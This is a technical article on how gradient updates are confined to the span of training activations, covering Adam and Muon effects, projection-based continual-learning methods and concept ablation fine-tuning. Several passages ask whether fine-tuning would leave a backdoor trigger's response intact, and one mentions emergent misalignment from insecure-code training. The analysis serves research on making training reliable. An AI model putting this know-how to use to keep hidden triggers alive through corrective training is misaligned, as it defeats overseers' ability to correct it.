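For a network with a single output f, the effect of one small gradient step on any input is a sum over layers. Let aₗ(x) be the activation that layer l receives for input x. Let dₗ(x) be the error signal that the layer would receive if f itself were the loss. Then the derivative of f with respect to the layer's weights is the outer product dₗ(x)aₗ(x)ᵀ. If the step trains on an example x₁, and e is the derivative of the actual loss with respect to f, the output on x changes by approximately

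−ηe Σₗ [aₗ(x₁)·aₗ(x)] [dₗ(x₁)·dₗ(x)]

Each layer contributes the dot product of two activations multiplied by the dot product of two error signals. With a batch, the formula also sums over training examples, and in a language model it sums over every pair of token positions. *Feature Learning and Signal Propagation in Deep Neural Networks* (Lou, Mingard et al., 2021) uses this factorisation to study how much each layer learns.

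In the two-layer example without ReLU, each layer contributes 10 for the input a + u. The formula predicts a change of −0.1 × 0.5 × 20 = −1, and the true change is −0.975. For u alone, both activation dot products are zero, so the output stays at −3 after this first step.

A layer contributes nothing if its activations for the two inputs are orthogonal, or if its error signals are. A layer's update can therefore leave the output for a new input unchanged even when the activations there resemble those of a training input, as long as the error signals are orthogonal. Lou and colleagues prove that in very deep random ReLU networks, the activations of different inputs become almost parallel in the later layers, while their error signals become almost orthogonal in the earliest ones. In the later layers, then, only the error signals could prevent an update from affecting a new input.

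The formula is accurate for one small step of plain gradient descent. Over a whole run, the activations and error signals change along with the weights. If they barely change, which researchers call the lazy regime, you can approximate them by their original values. This approximation ignores span drift, which occurs when one layer's update acts on inputs that another layer's update has already changed. In feature learning, where the network's internal representations adapt to the data, the original values are no longer a good approximation.

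### What if the orthogonality is only approximate?

Cosentino gives bounds in both directions for methods that try to keep updates orthogonal to old data. Let ε be the largest change in the outputs on old inputs, on average and to first order, that an allowed weight change of length 1 can cause. For a well-trained model, and under an assumption about how the loss curves, some allowed change of small length ρ raises the old loss by at least about

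cρ²ε²

where c is a constant that depends on the model. By a companion theorem, no allowed change of that length raises the old loss by more than a larger constant times ρ²ε². Halving ε therefore cuts the worst possible damage to roughly a quarter, but only ε = 0 removes it to this order. The lower bound is about the worst allowed update, and Cosentino does not show that training would choose it.

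Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, prove a lower bound for the update that training makes. They fine-tune a model on m examples with squared error and measure spillover, which is half the average squared change in the model's outputs on a separate set of evaluation inputs.

Awasthi and colleagues treat all the model's weights as one long vector. For a model with one output, the derivative of the output with respect to every weight, taken at a training example, is a direction in weight space. The directions from all m training examples span what they call the fine-tuning tangent space. For a single linear layer with one output, this space is the span of the training inputs.

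They then define the tangent-space overlap γ. Take every weight change of length 1 inside the tangent space, and calculate the root-mean-square change in output that it causes on the evaluation inputs, to first order. γ is the smallest of these values. The theorem is

spillover ≥ c(γ‖r₀‖/σ)²

Here r₀ is the vector of the model's initial errors on the fine-tuning examples, c is a constant, and σ is the largest change in the outputs on those examples that a weight change of length 1 can cause, again to first order.

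To correct errors of total size ‖r₀‖, the weights have to move by at least about ‖r₀‖/σ. Gradient descent makes nearly all of this movement inside the tangent space, where every direction changes the evaluation outputs by at least γ per unit of length. The tangent space turns slightly during training, and the outputs aren't exactly linear in the weights, but the proof shows that these two effects are too small to cancel the change in the evaluation outputs.

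Suppose a linear regression model starts with an error of 1 on each of m examples, and all inputs have length about 1 and point in random directions in d dimensions. The bound is then a constant times m/d. This matches the earlier result that a random input has, on average, a fraction m/d of its squared length inside a span of m dimensions.

### How far does the spillover theorem reach?

The theorem assumes few examples, small initial errors and derivatives that change slowly as the weights move. Together, these conditions keep training in the lazy regime. The theorem also gets weaker as the dataset grows. γ is a minimum over the whole tangent space, so it is zero if even one direction doesn't change the outputs on the evaluation inputs.

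For the same reason, the theorem doesn't determine what happens to one triggered prompt. If a model has a single output and trains on two or more examples with independent derivatives, some direction in the tangent space leaves the output on that prompt unchanged to first order, so γ = 0 and the bound is trivial. Even a positive bound would show only that outputs change, not that a backdoor stops working.

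Awasthi and colleagues tested the idea on three small models: a linear model, a two-layer ReLU network, and a single attention layer followed by a small feed-forward network. Each input was a sequence of five 80-dimensional vectors. They pretrained each model on 5,000 examples from two populations, A and B, then fine-tuned it on 8 to 100 examples from A with altered labels and measured how much its outputs on B changed.

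In one set of experiments, the vectors in each population lay close to a six-dimensional subspace, and the number of directions that the two subspaces shared went from none to all six. These are the average squared changes on B after fine-tuning on 32 examples from A:

| Model | No shared directions | All directions shared |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.0026 | 0.1555 |
| Attention and feed-forward | 0.0062 | 0.1493 |

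The spillover rose with the measured tangent-space overlap. It was small but not zero when the subspaces shared no directions. The inputs contained some noise in all directions and the fine-tuning used Adam, either of which could explain the remaining spillover.

Another set of experiments tested whether inputs far from the fine-tuning data are less affected by fine-tuning. Populations A and B had the same mean and no preferred direction, but B had a larger variance, so its points were further from the fine-tuning examples. The spillover on B grew with this distance.

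This result rules out plain distance as a predictor of spillover. That is less surprising given that longer inputs get larger changes in a linear model, so the experiment leaves open whether similarity of direction predicts spillover. In the subspace experiments, similarity of direction did predict it.

The size of the weight change also predicted spillover poorly. In the attention model, a penalty on moving away from the pretrained weights substantially reduced the total weight change, but the spillover remained large when the overlap was large. This is consistent with the theorem, because fitting the new labels requires some movement in the tangent space, however small the rest of the update is.

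Awasthi and colleagues suggest that tangent-space overlap might explain emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely. They did not test this on language models.

### Weight directions that training barely changes

In the examples so far, fine-tuning changes more than the one-layer theorem would suggest. But there is also evidence that training a whole network leaves most directions in weight space almost unchanged. In *Understanding Gradient Descent Through the Training Jacobian*, Belrose and Scherlis (2024) trained a network with 4,810 parameters to recognise small images of handwritten digits. They then calculated the training Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how a tiny change to each starting parameter would change every final parameter.

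When a single linear layer is trained with plain gradient descent, the rows of its updates stay in the span of the training inputs, so training leaves a change to the starting weights intact if all the rows of that change are orthogonal to the span.

Belrose and Scherlis found similar behaviour in about 3,000 of the 4,810 directions, which they call the bulk. Training left changes to the starting weights in these directions almost unmodified. In a representative bulk direction, this held even for changes a million times larger than the smallest one they tried. Training magnified changes in about 500 other directions and partly cancelled them in about 750.

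They next changed the trained network's weights along individual directions. Changes along bulk directions had almost no effect on predictions for ordinary test images. On white noise, these changes had about as much effect as changes along the other directions. On digits with inverted colours, the difference between the two kinds of change was also much smaller than on ordinary images. So the weights along directions that training left alone still affected the network's behaviour, but mainly on inputs unlike the training data.

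The bulk depended on the images much more than on the labels. Shuffling the labels or starting from different random weights gave a similar bulk, while training on white noise left hardly any bulk. This agrees with the one-layer theorem, in which the unchanged directions depend on the activations, not the targets.

Exact orthogonality probably accounts for only part of the bulk. In an untrained network, about 600 directions had an extremely small effect on predictions for the test images. These directions overlapped strongly with the bulk, but the bulk had about five times as many. Most of the bulk's directions must therefore have had some effect on those predictions, though too little for 25 passes through the data to move the parameters much along them.

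Belrose and Scherlis also used Adam to train a larger image network with 61,706 parameters. Training again left most directions nearly unchanged in size, even though Adam breaks exact span confinement. The calculation took hundreds of processor-days and did not include the directions themselves, so they could not test how these directions affect the network's behavior on unusual inputs. Both networks started from random weights, and neither contained a trained backdoor. Tests on noise and inverted digits show that the preserved weights can matter on strange inputs, but a backdoor trigger will keep working only if the surrounding layers also continue to use those weights in the same way.

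## What is left of the span when the fine-tuning dataset is large?

A large fine-tuning dataset normally leaves no direction exactly orthogonal to the training activations. A layer of width 4,096 can have at most 4,096 linearly independent input activations, and every token supplies one activation. Three batches of 16 sequences, at 100 tokens per sequence, already supply 4,800. The theorem then places no restriction on the total update, but gradient descent still changes the layer's response faster along directions where the training activations have large components than along directions where they have small ones.

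Measurements support the counting argument. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) collected 10 million activations at each of several points in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, which has a width of 4,096, and calculated their singular values, which show how strongly the data use each direction. In the residual stream, every singular value was more than 1 per cent of the largest. Attention outputs used fewer directions, with only 74.7 per cent of their singular values exceeding that threshold, but the next linear layer takes the whole stream as input. These activations came from broad web text, and narrow fine-tuning data might use fewer directions.

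Some input coordinates stay exactly zero no matter how large the dataset is, such as the one-hot coordinate of a token that never occurs or the output of a ReLU neuron that never fires.

### Degrees of use

The activation covariance C is the average of aaᵀ over all training tokens. For a direction u of length 1,

uᵀCu = average of (a·u)²

This number is the direction's activation energy (its variance, if you subtract the mean activation first). It is zero exactly when u is orthogonal to every activation, so we can use C to find which directions are orthogonal to all the activations and how much energy every other direction has. The eigenvectors of C are mutually orthogonal directions, and the eigenvalue λ of each is its activation energy.

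Suppose 99 training tokens have the activation a = (3, 1) from the running example and one has u = (1, −3). The span is now the whole plane, so the theorem no longer rules out updates along u. But the second-moment matrix of the activations has eigenvalues 9.9 along a and 0.1 along u, so u contributes only a ninety-ninth as much to it as a does.

The energy limits how far plain gradient descent can change the response to u. If the loss is an average over tokens, the gradient G is the average of δaᵀ, and Gu is the average of δ(a·u). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

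‖Gu‖ ≤ D √(uᵀCu)

where D is the root-mean-square length of the error signals. After T steps of size η, the response to u has therefore changed by at most ηTD√(uᵀCu), if D and the energy stay at or below these values throughout. Zero energy gives the original theorem. The square root makes this a fairly weak limit, because a direction with a ten-thousandth of the energy can still receive an update a hundredth as large.

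Ruscio and Thompson give a similar bound for a whole subspace. Let P be the projection onto the leading directions, meaning the ones with the most energy. Put the activations into the rows of a matrix X and the error signals into the columns of a matrix E, so that the summed gradient is EX. Then

‖EX(I − P)‖ ≤ ‖E‖₂ ‖X(I − P)‖

The left side is the size of the gradient outside the leading subspace, ‖E‖₂ is the largest singular value of E, and the last factor measures how much of the activations lies outside that subspace. If the activations are small there, the gradient must be small there too.

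This bound limits the absolute size of the leak but not its share of the gradient. Suppose the model in the example already fits the 99 common tokens perfectly, so their error signals are zero, but gets the rare one wrong. The whole gradient then points along u, even though u has only 1 per cent of the activation energy.

Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, derive the Cauchy–Schwarz bound for activations that lie close to a smooth curved surface. They conclude that the gradient's component pointing off the surface is much smaller than its component along the surface. That conclusion needs an extra assumption, because both results are upper bounds, and cancellation could also make the component along the surface small.

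### How errors affect the gradient's direction

If the error signals are unrelated to the activations, a direction's share of the gradient's energy equals its share of the activation energy. To see why, suppose the error signals are independent of the activations and of each other, with mean zero. Squaring Gu gives one term for every pair of tokens. The terms that combine two different tokens are zero on average, and the remaining ones add up to a multiple of uᵀCu. In the example, u would receive 1 per cent of the gradient energy. (A nonzero mean would add the bias-like part along the mean activation μ.)

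Errors that come from wrong weights follow a different rule. In linear regression with squared error, let W* be the weights that fit the data best. The gradient is

G = (W − W*)C

so along an eigenvector q it equals λ(W − W*)q. Halving the eigenvalue now halves the gradient itself, which cuts its energy to a quarter. In the example, u receives as large a gradient as a only if the layer's error on u is 99 times as large. A few training examples that weakly activate a trigger's direction could therefore still change the response to it, but only if the model makes very large errors on them.

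Large errors can also outweigh variance in networks with a hidden layer. *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar, 2025) analyses two-layer networks whose inputs vary much more in one direction than in any other. The gradient of the first layer is then close to a matrix of rank one or two, with one part along the dominant direction and the other along a sum of the inputs weighted by their errors.

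Suppose the inputs are scaled so that no direction except the dominant one has a variance above 1. With n training examples and a smooth activation function, the error-weighted part of the gradient can outweigh the part along the dominant direction while that direction's extra variance is below roughly √n, provided the errors are nearly uncorrelated with it. Between √n and n, both parts can matter, and above n the dominant direction's part is larger. ReLU weakens the error-weighted part. The theory assumes fewer examples than input dimensions, so some directions are still exactly orthogonal to the data.

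Low-rank updates are common in practice. In *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation of Large Models*, Balzano, Ding and colleagues (2026) show that training several image networks substantially changed only a small share of one layer's singular values, but they say that the mathematical explanation is almost entirely limited to deep linear networks. Low rank also doesn't determine an update's direction, since a single example with a rare activation produces a rank-one gradient along that activation.

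In language models, both common words and large errors strengthen the leading gradient directions. *Spectra* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examined Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. About 1.5 per cent of the gradient's directions had singular values 10 to 100 times larger than the rest. In the smallest model, dividing each token's loss by the token's frequency cut the largest singular value by more than 25 per cent. Shuffling the words in each sentence, which made the model's predictions much worse, raised the leading values by up to 75 per cent. Only a small fraction of samples contributed noticeably to the weakest directions, so the gradient in those directions varied a lot from batch to batch.

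### How fast each direction learns

The regression formula also gives the speed of learning. Each step multiplies the remaining error W − W* by (I − ηC), so the error along an eigenvector shrinks by the factor 1 − ηλ. After T steps, training has completed the fraction

1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵀ

of the correction, where T is an exponent and not a transpose. The formula has a long history, and *Implicit Regularization of Accelerated Methods in Hilbert Spaces* (2019) already calls the induction behind it classical. It gives these results:

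| ηλ | Correction after 1,000 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.996% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 63% | 99.995% |
| 0.0001 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.00001 | 1.0% | 9.5% |

A small eigenvalue slows the correction but doesn't prevent it. In the example with 99 common tokens and one rare one, a step size of 0.1 gives ηλ = 0.99 along a and 0.01 along u, so one step completes 99 per cent of the correction along a and 1 per cent along u. After 500 steps, the correction along u is also 99 per cent complete.

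The largest eigenvalue limits the step size, because training diverges if ηλ exceeds 2. In the residual stream that Wang and colleagues measured, singular values above 1 per cent of the largest correspond to eigenvalues above a ten-thousandth of the largest. If η were the inverse of the largest eigenvalue, ηλ would be at least 0.0001 in each of these directions, and the slowest would complete about 63 per cent of its correction in 10,000 steps. This is a rough guide to fine-tuning, which uses a different loss and often smaller steps. Wang and colleagues also subtracted the mean activation and left out extreme outliers. Including either would have increased the largest eigenvalue.

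*Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) applies the formula to a simple model that predicts each token from the one before it. The inputs are one-hot vectors, so the eigenvalues are the token frequencies. Under Zipf's law, a token's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. If the step size suits the most common token, the token at rank 10,000 has ηλ = 0.0001, and its correction is 9.5 per cent complete after 1,000 steps. The number of steps gradient descent needs to reach a small error grows almost in proportion to vocabulary size. For sign descent, the simplified version of Adam, it grows only with the square root of vocabulary size, so rare directions should be less protected under Adam.

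You can't infer the eigenvalues from how well a model performs. In *Spectral Lens*, Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026) trained language models with up to 3.57 billion parameters and found that runs with different batch sizes had clearly different activation spectra at the same loss. These models were trained from scratch, but the result suggests that estimates for fine-tuning should also use activations from the model being fine-tuned.

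Longer training can increase the error in weakly used directions. *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) splits the expected error along each eigenvector into two parts. One is the true signal not yet learned, which shrinks at every step. The other is noise from the training targets, which grows towards σ²/(nλ), where σ² is the noise variance, n is the number of examples and λ is the eigenvalue. When λ is small, this noise can eventually exceed the error before training.

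*Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow* (Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud, 2026) analyses this effect in a whole weight matrix. In its model, half the directions have an eigenvalue of 1 (fast) and half have 0.01 (slow), and the targets follow a simple rule plus noise. The fast directions reveal the rule in the weights' spectrum early in training. For rules of intermediate strength, noise in the slow directions later hides it again, so the spectrum shows the rule only if training stops in between. This doesn't happen when the eigenvalues are nearly equal. In fine-tuning, the same process could greatly change the weights along a trigger's weakly used direction without moving the response towards any particular answer.

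### Where do real weight changes point?

Ruscio and Thompson measured the directions of weight changes in released models. They compared seven base models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families with 14 fine-tuned versions. For each layer, they found the 50 directions in which the activations varied most on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. They then calculated the share f of the weight change's energy in those directions and divided it by the share expected from a random orientation:

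relative subspace fraction = f / (50/d)

A randomly oriented change scores 1 on average. Changes to the query and key matrices averaged 2.08, ranging from 1.22 to 3.14. The value matrices and the first feed-forward matrices scored 1.36. The matrices that write the attention and feed-forward outputs into the residual stream scored 1.28, but this score describes the output side of the update, where the activations don't restrict its direction.

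These scores represent a small part of each update. At width 4,096, a score of 2 means that the 50 leading directions hold 2.4 per cent of the update's energy. The activations are far more concentrated. In OLMo-2-1B, 50 of the 2,048 directions held 30 to 42 per cent of the activation energy, so an update with the same distribution would score between 12 and 17.

(This concentration is compatible with a nearly full span. Wang and colleagues report an effective rank of about 90 per cent of the width for the residual stream, but they calculate it from singular values, which are the square roots of the energies. If 50 of 2,048 directions shared 36 per cent of the energy equally and the others shared the rest, this measure would still be about 92 per cent.)

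For six of the fine-tuned models, Ruscio and Thompson compared the activations with the query and key updates at one layer, two thirds of the way through the model. DPO is a form of preference training that uses pairs of better and worse answers. These are the shares in the 50 leading directions:

| Model and training | Activation variance | Weight change | Random change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, supervised | 47.7% | 2.7% | 1.6% |
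| Llama-3.2-3B, DPO | 47.7% | 4.0% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, supervised | 44.2% | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, supervised | 61.0% | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, supervised | 42.7% | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| Mistral-7B, supervised | 46.9% | 1.6% | 1.2% |

At least 96 per cent of each update lies outside the leading directions. Their share of the update is 12 to 29 times smaller than their share of the activation variance. If the graded argument described these models well, the second and third columns would be similar.

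### How much of the difference comes from Adam?

To look for the cause, Ruscio and Thompson trained Pythia-410M for 128 steps in three ways: on more WikiText, on example answers, and with DPO. They measured the relative subspace fraction of the query and key matrices at several stages of the update. In the "shuffled" version, they paired each error signal with the activation of a different token. The last column shows the sum of the clipped gradients from the same run, as in plain gradient descent.

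| Training | Raw gradient | Shuffled gradient | Adam step | Total change | Sum of gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText | 10.0 | 9.8 | 5.9 | 6.7 | 10.8 |
| Example answers | 7.6 | 7.9 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| DPO | 7.6 | 7.9 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 7.6 |

The raw gradients fit the graded argument well. In the WikiText run, the leading directions' share of the gradient energy was 1.01 times their share of the activation variance. Shuffling barely changed the scores, which supports treating the error signals as unrelated to the activations. More than 90 per cent of the total length of the tokens' contributions cancelled when they were summed, but the cancellation was about equal inside and outside the leading subspace.

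For the other two runs, the ratio was 0.71 instead of 1.01. Shuffling hardly changed the scores in these runs either, so the pairing of errors with activations doesn't explain the shortfall. A more likely cause is that the reference directions came from WikiText, while these runs trained on chat data.

Adam roughly halved the concentration. Pythia-410M has a width of 1,024, so a score of 10 means 49 per cent of the energy is in the leading directions, and a score of 3.1 means 15 per cent is. In the running example, Adam's first step puts 20 per cent of its energy along u.

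Ruscio and Thompson attribute the much larger shortfall in the released models to the same effect over longer training. They did not track the effect over such a run, and other causes probably contribute, such as weight decay, which their short runs did not use. The score also depends on the reference text. For Mistral-7B, it rose from 2.22 with WikiText to 3.26 with assistant conversations.

The result also depends on more than the inputs. Over the last 15,000 steps of Pythia-410M's pretraining, the changes to the query matrices scored 5.04 and those to the key matrices scored 1.57, although both kinds of matrix receive the same activations.

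AdamW spreads its updates more evenly across directions than plain gradient descent does, but much less evenly than an optimiser that could rescale each direction separately. Huang and colleagues used the second baseline and found that AdamW makes updates in weak directions about a hundred times smaller than separate scaling would, because the leading directions account for about 97 per cent of the energy in its running averages of squared gradients. Their finding is consistent with the results above, which use plain gradient descent as the baseline.

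Gradients can also become less concentrated during training. Bernas and colleagues took the leading activation directions from early checkpoints of ten language models and measured the ratio of gradient energy in those directions to gradient energy in an equal number of orthogonal directions. The ratio was often 10 or more early in training and usually smaller later. In the last layer of EuroBERT-210m, it fell from 18.6 to 1.66. They kept the same directions throughout, so part of the fall may come from the activations moving to new directions.

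### What a small change means for a hidden behaviour

A direction with little activation energy can still matter to the model's output. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) reports that the eight directions with the most variance changed a model's output only about a fifth as much as eight random directions did. In GPT-2 small, one or two directions held nearly all the final layer's variance, but keeping only the leading 32 raised perplexity from 29.3 to 269. Low-variance directions therefore contain much of what the model uses to predict ordinary text, and they could also support a hidden behaviour.

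An update spread almost evenly over all directions changes the layer's response to each one only slightly. A randomly oriented ΔW changes the response to a unit vector u by about ‖ΔW‖/√d. If the original layer responds to u about as strongly as to a typical direction, that response has size about ‖W‖/√d, so the relative change is about ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖. Fine-tuning that changes the weights by 1 per cent of their norm therefore changes the response to u by about 1 per cent. The trigger's contribution stays nearly the same even though the update is not confined to any subspace.

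Real updates are not entirely random. Ruscio and Thompson found that in supervised fine-tuning of OLMo 2, the leading singular directions of the original weights received 8.6 times as large a share of the query and key updates' energy as they would in a random update. If u were one of these directions, the layer's response to it would typically change by about three times as much as under a random update. The layer would also respond more strongly to u before fine-tuning, so the relative change could be larger or smaller than 1 per cent.

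## What happens when updates are deliberately kept out of chosen directions?

If no weight update has a component along some direction, the layer's response to that direction should stay the same. Researchers have built training methods that enforce this condition, and the results test the span argument in whole networks. The methods preserve old behaviour well when they protect nearly all the directions it depends on. Blocking a single unwanted concept is less reliable, because the model can often learn the same behaviour another way.

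Most of these methods come from continual learning, where data from earlier tasks are usually unavailable and training on a new task often worsens performance on the old ones.

### Gradient Projection Memory

Saha and colleagues used the outer-product formula to design a method called Gradient Projection Memory. The network learns its first task normally. The method then works as follows:

1. Run a random sample of the task's examples through the network and put each layer's input activations into the columns of a matrix R.
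2. Take the singular value decomposition of R. Each squared singular value is the energy that the activations have in one input direction.
3. Keep the fewest directions that together hold a chosen share of the energy, such as 95 per cent, and store them as the columns of a matrix M.
4. On the next task, replace every gradient G with G − GMMᵀ.

After each further task, the method removes the part of the new activations that already lies in the span of M, then adds the leading directions of the remainder to M.

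Every row of the changed gradient is orthogonal to the stored directions, so plain gradient descent leaves the layer's response to them unchanged. Suppose the old task's activation was a = (3, 1) and the new task's is (4, −2), with error signal 1 and step size 0.1. An ordinary step changes the output by −2 on the new input and by −1 on the old one. Projection changes the gradient from (4, −2) to (1, −3), so the step changes the output by −1 on the new input and does not change it on the old one. If the new activation were (6, 2), a multiple of a, projection would remove the whole gradient and the layer could not learn from that input.

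The experiments came close to meeting the theorem's conditions. Saha and colleagues trained image classifiers with plain SGD, used no biases, and trained the normalisation parameters only on the first task. The table compares the results with joint training, which uses the data from all the tasks at once:

| Tasks | Average accuracy | Forgetting | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 72.5% | 0 points | 79.6% |
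| miniImageNet, 20 tasks | 60.4% | 0 points | 69.5% |
| Five different datasets | 91.2% | 1 point | 91.5% |
| Permuted MNIST, 10 tasks | 93.9% | 3 points | 96.7% |

On CIFAR-100, a method that stores old examples and adjusts its gradients to suit them lost 15 points of accuracy on earlier tasks. The near-zero forgetting when updates are kept out of the chosen directions at every layer is good evidence that the one-layer algebra carries over to a deep network. However, accuracy is a coarse measure, since a network's outputs can change without changing its predicted class. In the first three rows, each task also had its own final classifier, and the correct one was selected for the network.

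Saha and colleagues used one classifier for all tasks in Permuted MNIST, where each task shuffles the pixels of handwritten digits differently. They also lowered the first layer's energy threshold to 95 per cent so that the small network could keep learning. Both choices may have contributed to the higher forgetting.

The restriction that prevents forgetting also limits learning. On CIFAR-100 and miniImageNet, the method forgot nothing but scored 7 to 9 points below joint training, so it must have learned the later tasks less well. Some of the gap arises because joint training also lets tasks help each other. Five dissimilar datasets used up 78 per cent of the available directions, and once M covers the whole input space, no further learning is possible.

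Projection can also change the layer's output along directions that neither task was meant to affect. Suppose the stored direction is (1, 0) and the new activation is (3, 1). Projection turns the gradient into (0, 1), and a step of 0.1 changes the output on u = (1, −3) by +0.3. Ordinary gradient descent would have left that output unchanged, because u is orthogonal to (3, 1). The projection matrix doesn't map the new training span to itself, so it fails the earlier test for update rules. Protecting old tasks this way can therefore alter the response to a backdoor trigger that the new data never activate.

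### Protection from a near-null space

Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Training Networks in Null Space of Feature Covariance for Continual Learning*, start from the directions that old tasks hardly use. Their method, Adam-NSCL, keeps a running average of each layer's activation covariance matrix over all earlier tasks. The matrix stays the same size regardless of the amount of data. The method allows updates only along eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are at most a chosen multiple, usually 10 or 30, of the smallest eigenvalue.

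Adam-NSCL and Gradient Projection Memory choose from the same directions when given the same data, because the singular vectors of a set of activations are the eigenvectors of its covariance. *LibContinual* (2025), a paper on a continual-learning library, nevertheless calls Adam-NSCL more geometrically interpretable. The two methods differ in their cut-off and in when they project. Adam-NSCL projects the complete update that Adam computes from the ordinary gradient, so Adam's rescaling can't push the update back into a protected direction.

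Old inputs usually still have some component in the allowed directions, because real activations rarely leave any eigenvalue at zero. In the layers that Wang and colleagues examined, these directions held less than 5 per cent of the total energy. If λ is the largest eigenvalue among them, a weight change ΔW alters the layer's outputs on old data by at most λ‖ΔW‖² in mean square. This bound is small but not zero, and the errors can build up over layers and tasks.

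Forgetting was 1.6 points on 10 CIFAR-100 tasks, 3.7 on 20, and 6.1 on 25 TinyImageNet tasks. Raising the multiple from 10 to 50 nearly doubled forgetting on TinyImageNet, to 11.6 points. Average accuracy there rose from 58.3 to 59.1 per cent at a multiple of 20, then fell to 57.1 at 50. A slightly larger space therefore helps new tasks more than it hurts old ones. The approximation causes only part of the forgetting, because the method penalises changes to the normalisation parameters without preventing them, and these parameters affect every input.

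Later methods choose the space differently. *Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning* (2022) looks for directions that both the earlier and the current tasks barely use, and varies the strength of the constraint. LoRA-Null applies a similar idea to low-rank adapters. Attention layers need conditions on both queries and keys.

### A conflict with Adam

The order of projection and rescaling matters. *Hidden Failure Modes of Gradient Modification under Adam in Continual Learning* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies methods that change the gradient before passing it to Adam. These methods remove only a fraction α of the gradient g in each protected direction, which leaves (1 − α)g.

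In a protected direction, the numerator and the denominator of Adam's step both shrink by the factor 1 − α, so the effective learning rate, η/√v, grows by

1/(1 − α)

With α = 0.5, the method is designed to halve the step, but the learning rate doubles in the same direction, so in this one-direction model the step is as large as it would be without protection. In a real layer the two effects cancel only partially, because Adam rescales individual coordinates and protected directions rarely line up with the coordinate axes.

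Hu and colleagues measured the effective learning rate at eight values of α and found it within 8 per cent of the prediction. At α = 0.5, the rate was 2.14 times as high as with a repaired version of Adam. The repaired version uses the projected gradient in the numerator of the update and the original gradient in the denominator, so the denominator no longer shrinks.

They then trained a language model with 256 million parameters on eight kinds of text in turn, including Wikipedia, news and biomedical abstracts. They did this once with an ordinary sequence and once with tasks whose gradients overlapped heavily. In the adaptive versions, protection gets weaker as the overlap rises. These are the forgetting scores, where lower is better:

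| Method | Ordinary sequence | High overlap |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| Projection, fixed strength | 11.0 | 12.6 |
| Projection, adaptive strength | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| Repair, fixed strength | 9.1 | 14.1 |
| Repair, adaptive strength | 9.1 | 9.4 |

When overlap was high, two published projection methods scored 12.5 and 12.8, barely better than no protection. In the ordinary sequence, adjusting the denominator to match the effective learning rates closed about 80 per cent of the gap between projection and the repair, which is strong evidence for the proposed mechanism in this setting.

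The high-overlap results also need another explanation, because the repair alone increased forgetting and weaker protection reduced it. Another experiment suggests one. Hu and colleagues created overlap by mixing text from the old domain into the new one. As the share of old text rose from 0 to 80 per cent, forgetting without protection fell from 12.6 to 6.9, while forgetting with fixed projection rose from 8.8 to 13.1. Training on old text refreshes old knowledge, and projection probably blocked many of the updates that would have refreshed it.

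These scores test span confinement only indirectly. The methods in the main comparison protected only four directions taken from gradients per group of parameters, and the repair removed at most half of the gradient along those directions. The comparison also describes Adam-NSCL as passing projected gradients to Adam, but the original method projects Adam's finished update, which avoids this particular conflict. The score of 12.5 for Adam-NSCL may therefore not represent the original method.

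Hu and colleagues present the 1/(1 − α) formula as a diagnostic, not an exact theorem about Adam, and they describe the shrinking denominator as one of several causes. The repair lowered forgetting by 0.9 even under SGD with momentum, which has no such denominator. The method also requires knowing roughly when one task ends and the next begins. The largest model they tested was Llama 2-7B with low-rank adapters, where forgetting was 21.9 without protection, 13.2 with projection and 10.5 with the repair. They warn that the method would preserve unsafe behaviour from earlier training as well as useful knowledge.

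### Projection with Muon

With one-sided projection, Muon doesn't have this problem because it acts only on the output side. Every row of the update stays orthogonal to the stored directions, as long as the momentum contains only projected gradients.

Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Muon-OGD*, use a weaker condition. They take the leading output directions U and input directions V of the pretrained weights and require

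UᵀΔWV = 0

An update may still change the response to a protected input, as long as the change is orthogonal to the protected outputs. Muon's step generally violates this two-sided condition, so the method adds a correction UΛVᵀ to the momentum before the step and adjusts Λ over one or two rounds until the condition holds approximately.

On five text-classification tasks, T5-Large averaged 78.9 per cent with Muon-OGD and 75.9 per cent with OSFT, an earlier method that also protects leading singular directions. Ordinary sequential fine-tuning averaged 28.5 per cent and joint training 80.0. On fifteen tasks, Muon-OGD's lead over OSFT was smaller, at 72.0 per cent to 71.3, and joint training averaged 76.5. On a varied set of instruction tasks, Llama 2-7B-Chat lost 4.7 points on earlier tasks with Muon-OGD, 7.1 with OSFT and 8.3 with sequential fine-tuning.

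The main comparisons don't include Muon without the constraint, so they can't show how much protecting the directions contributed. This is a serious gap because Sincari and colleagues found that Muon alone can outperform dedicated continual-learning methods.

### Removing a concept from the activations

Another way to keep updates out of a direction is to remove that direction from the activations during training. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues, 2025) uses this to control what a model learns from its data. The main test is a case of emergent misalignment in which models trained to write insecure code also start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions.

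Let the columns of V now be perpendicular directions of length 1 that represent an unwanted concept. During fine-tuning, the method replaces an activation h with

h′ = h − VVᵀh

For a linear layer that takes h′ directly as input, the concept is now orthogonal to the training span, so plain gradient descent cannot change the layer's response to it. During backpropagation, the projection also removes the concept's component from the error signal that reaches earlier layers through h′, so they get no gradient along this path for producing more or less of the concept. After fine-tuning, the model runs without the projection.

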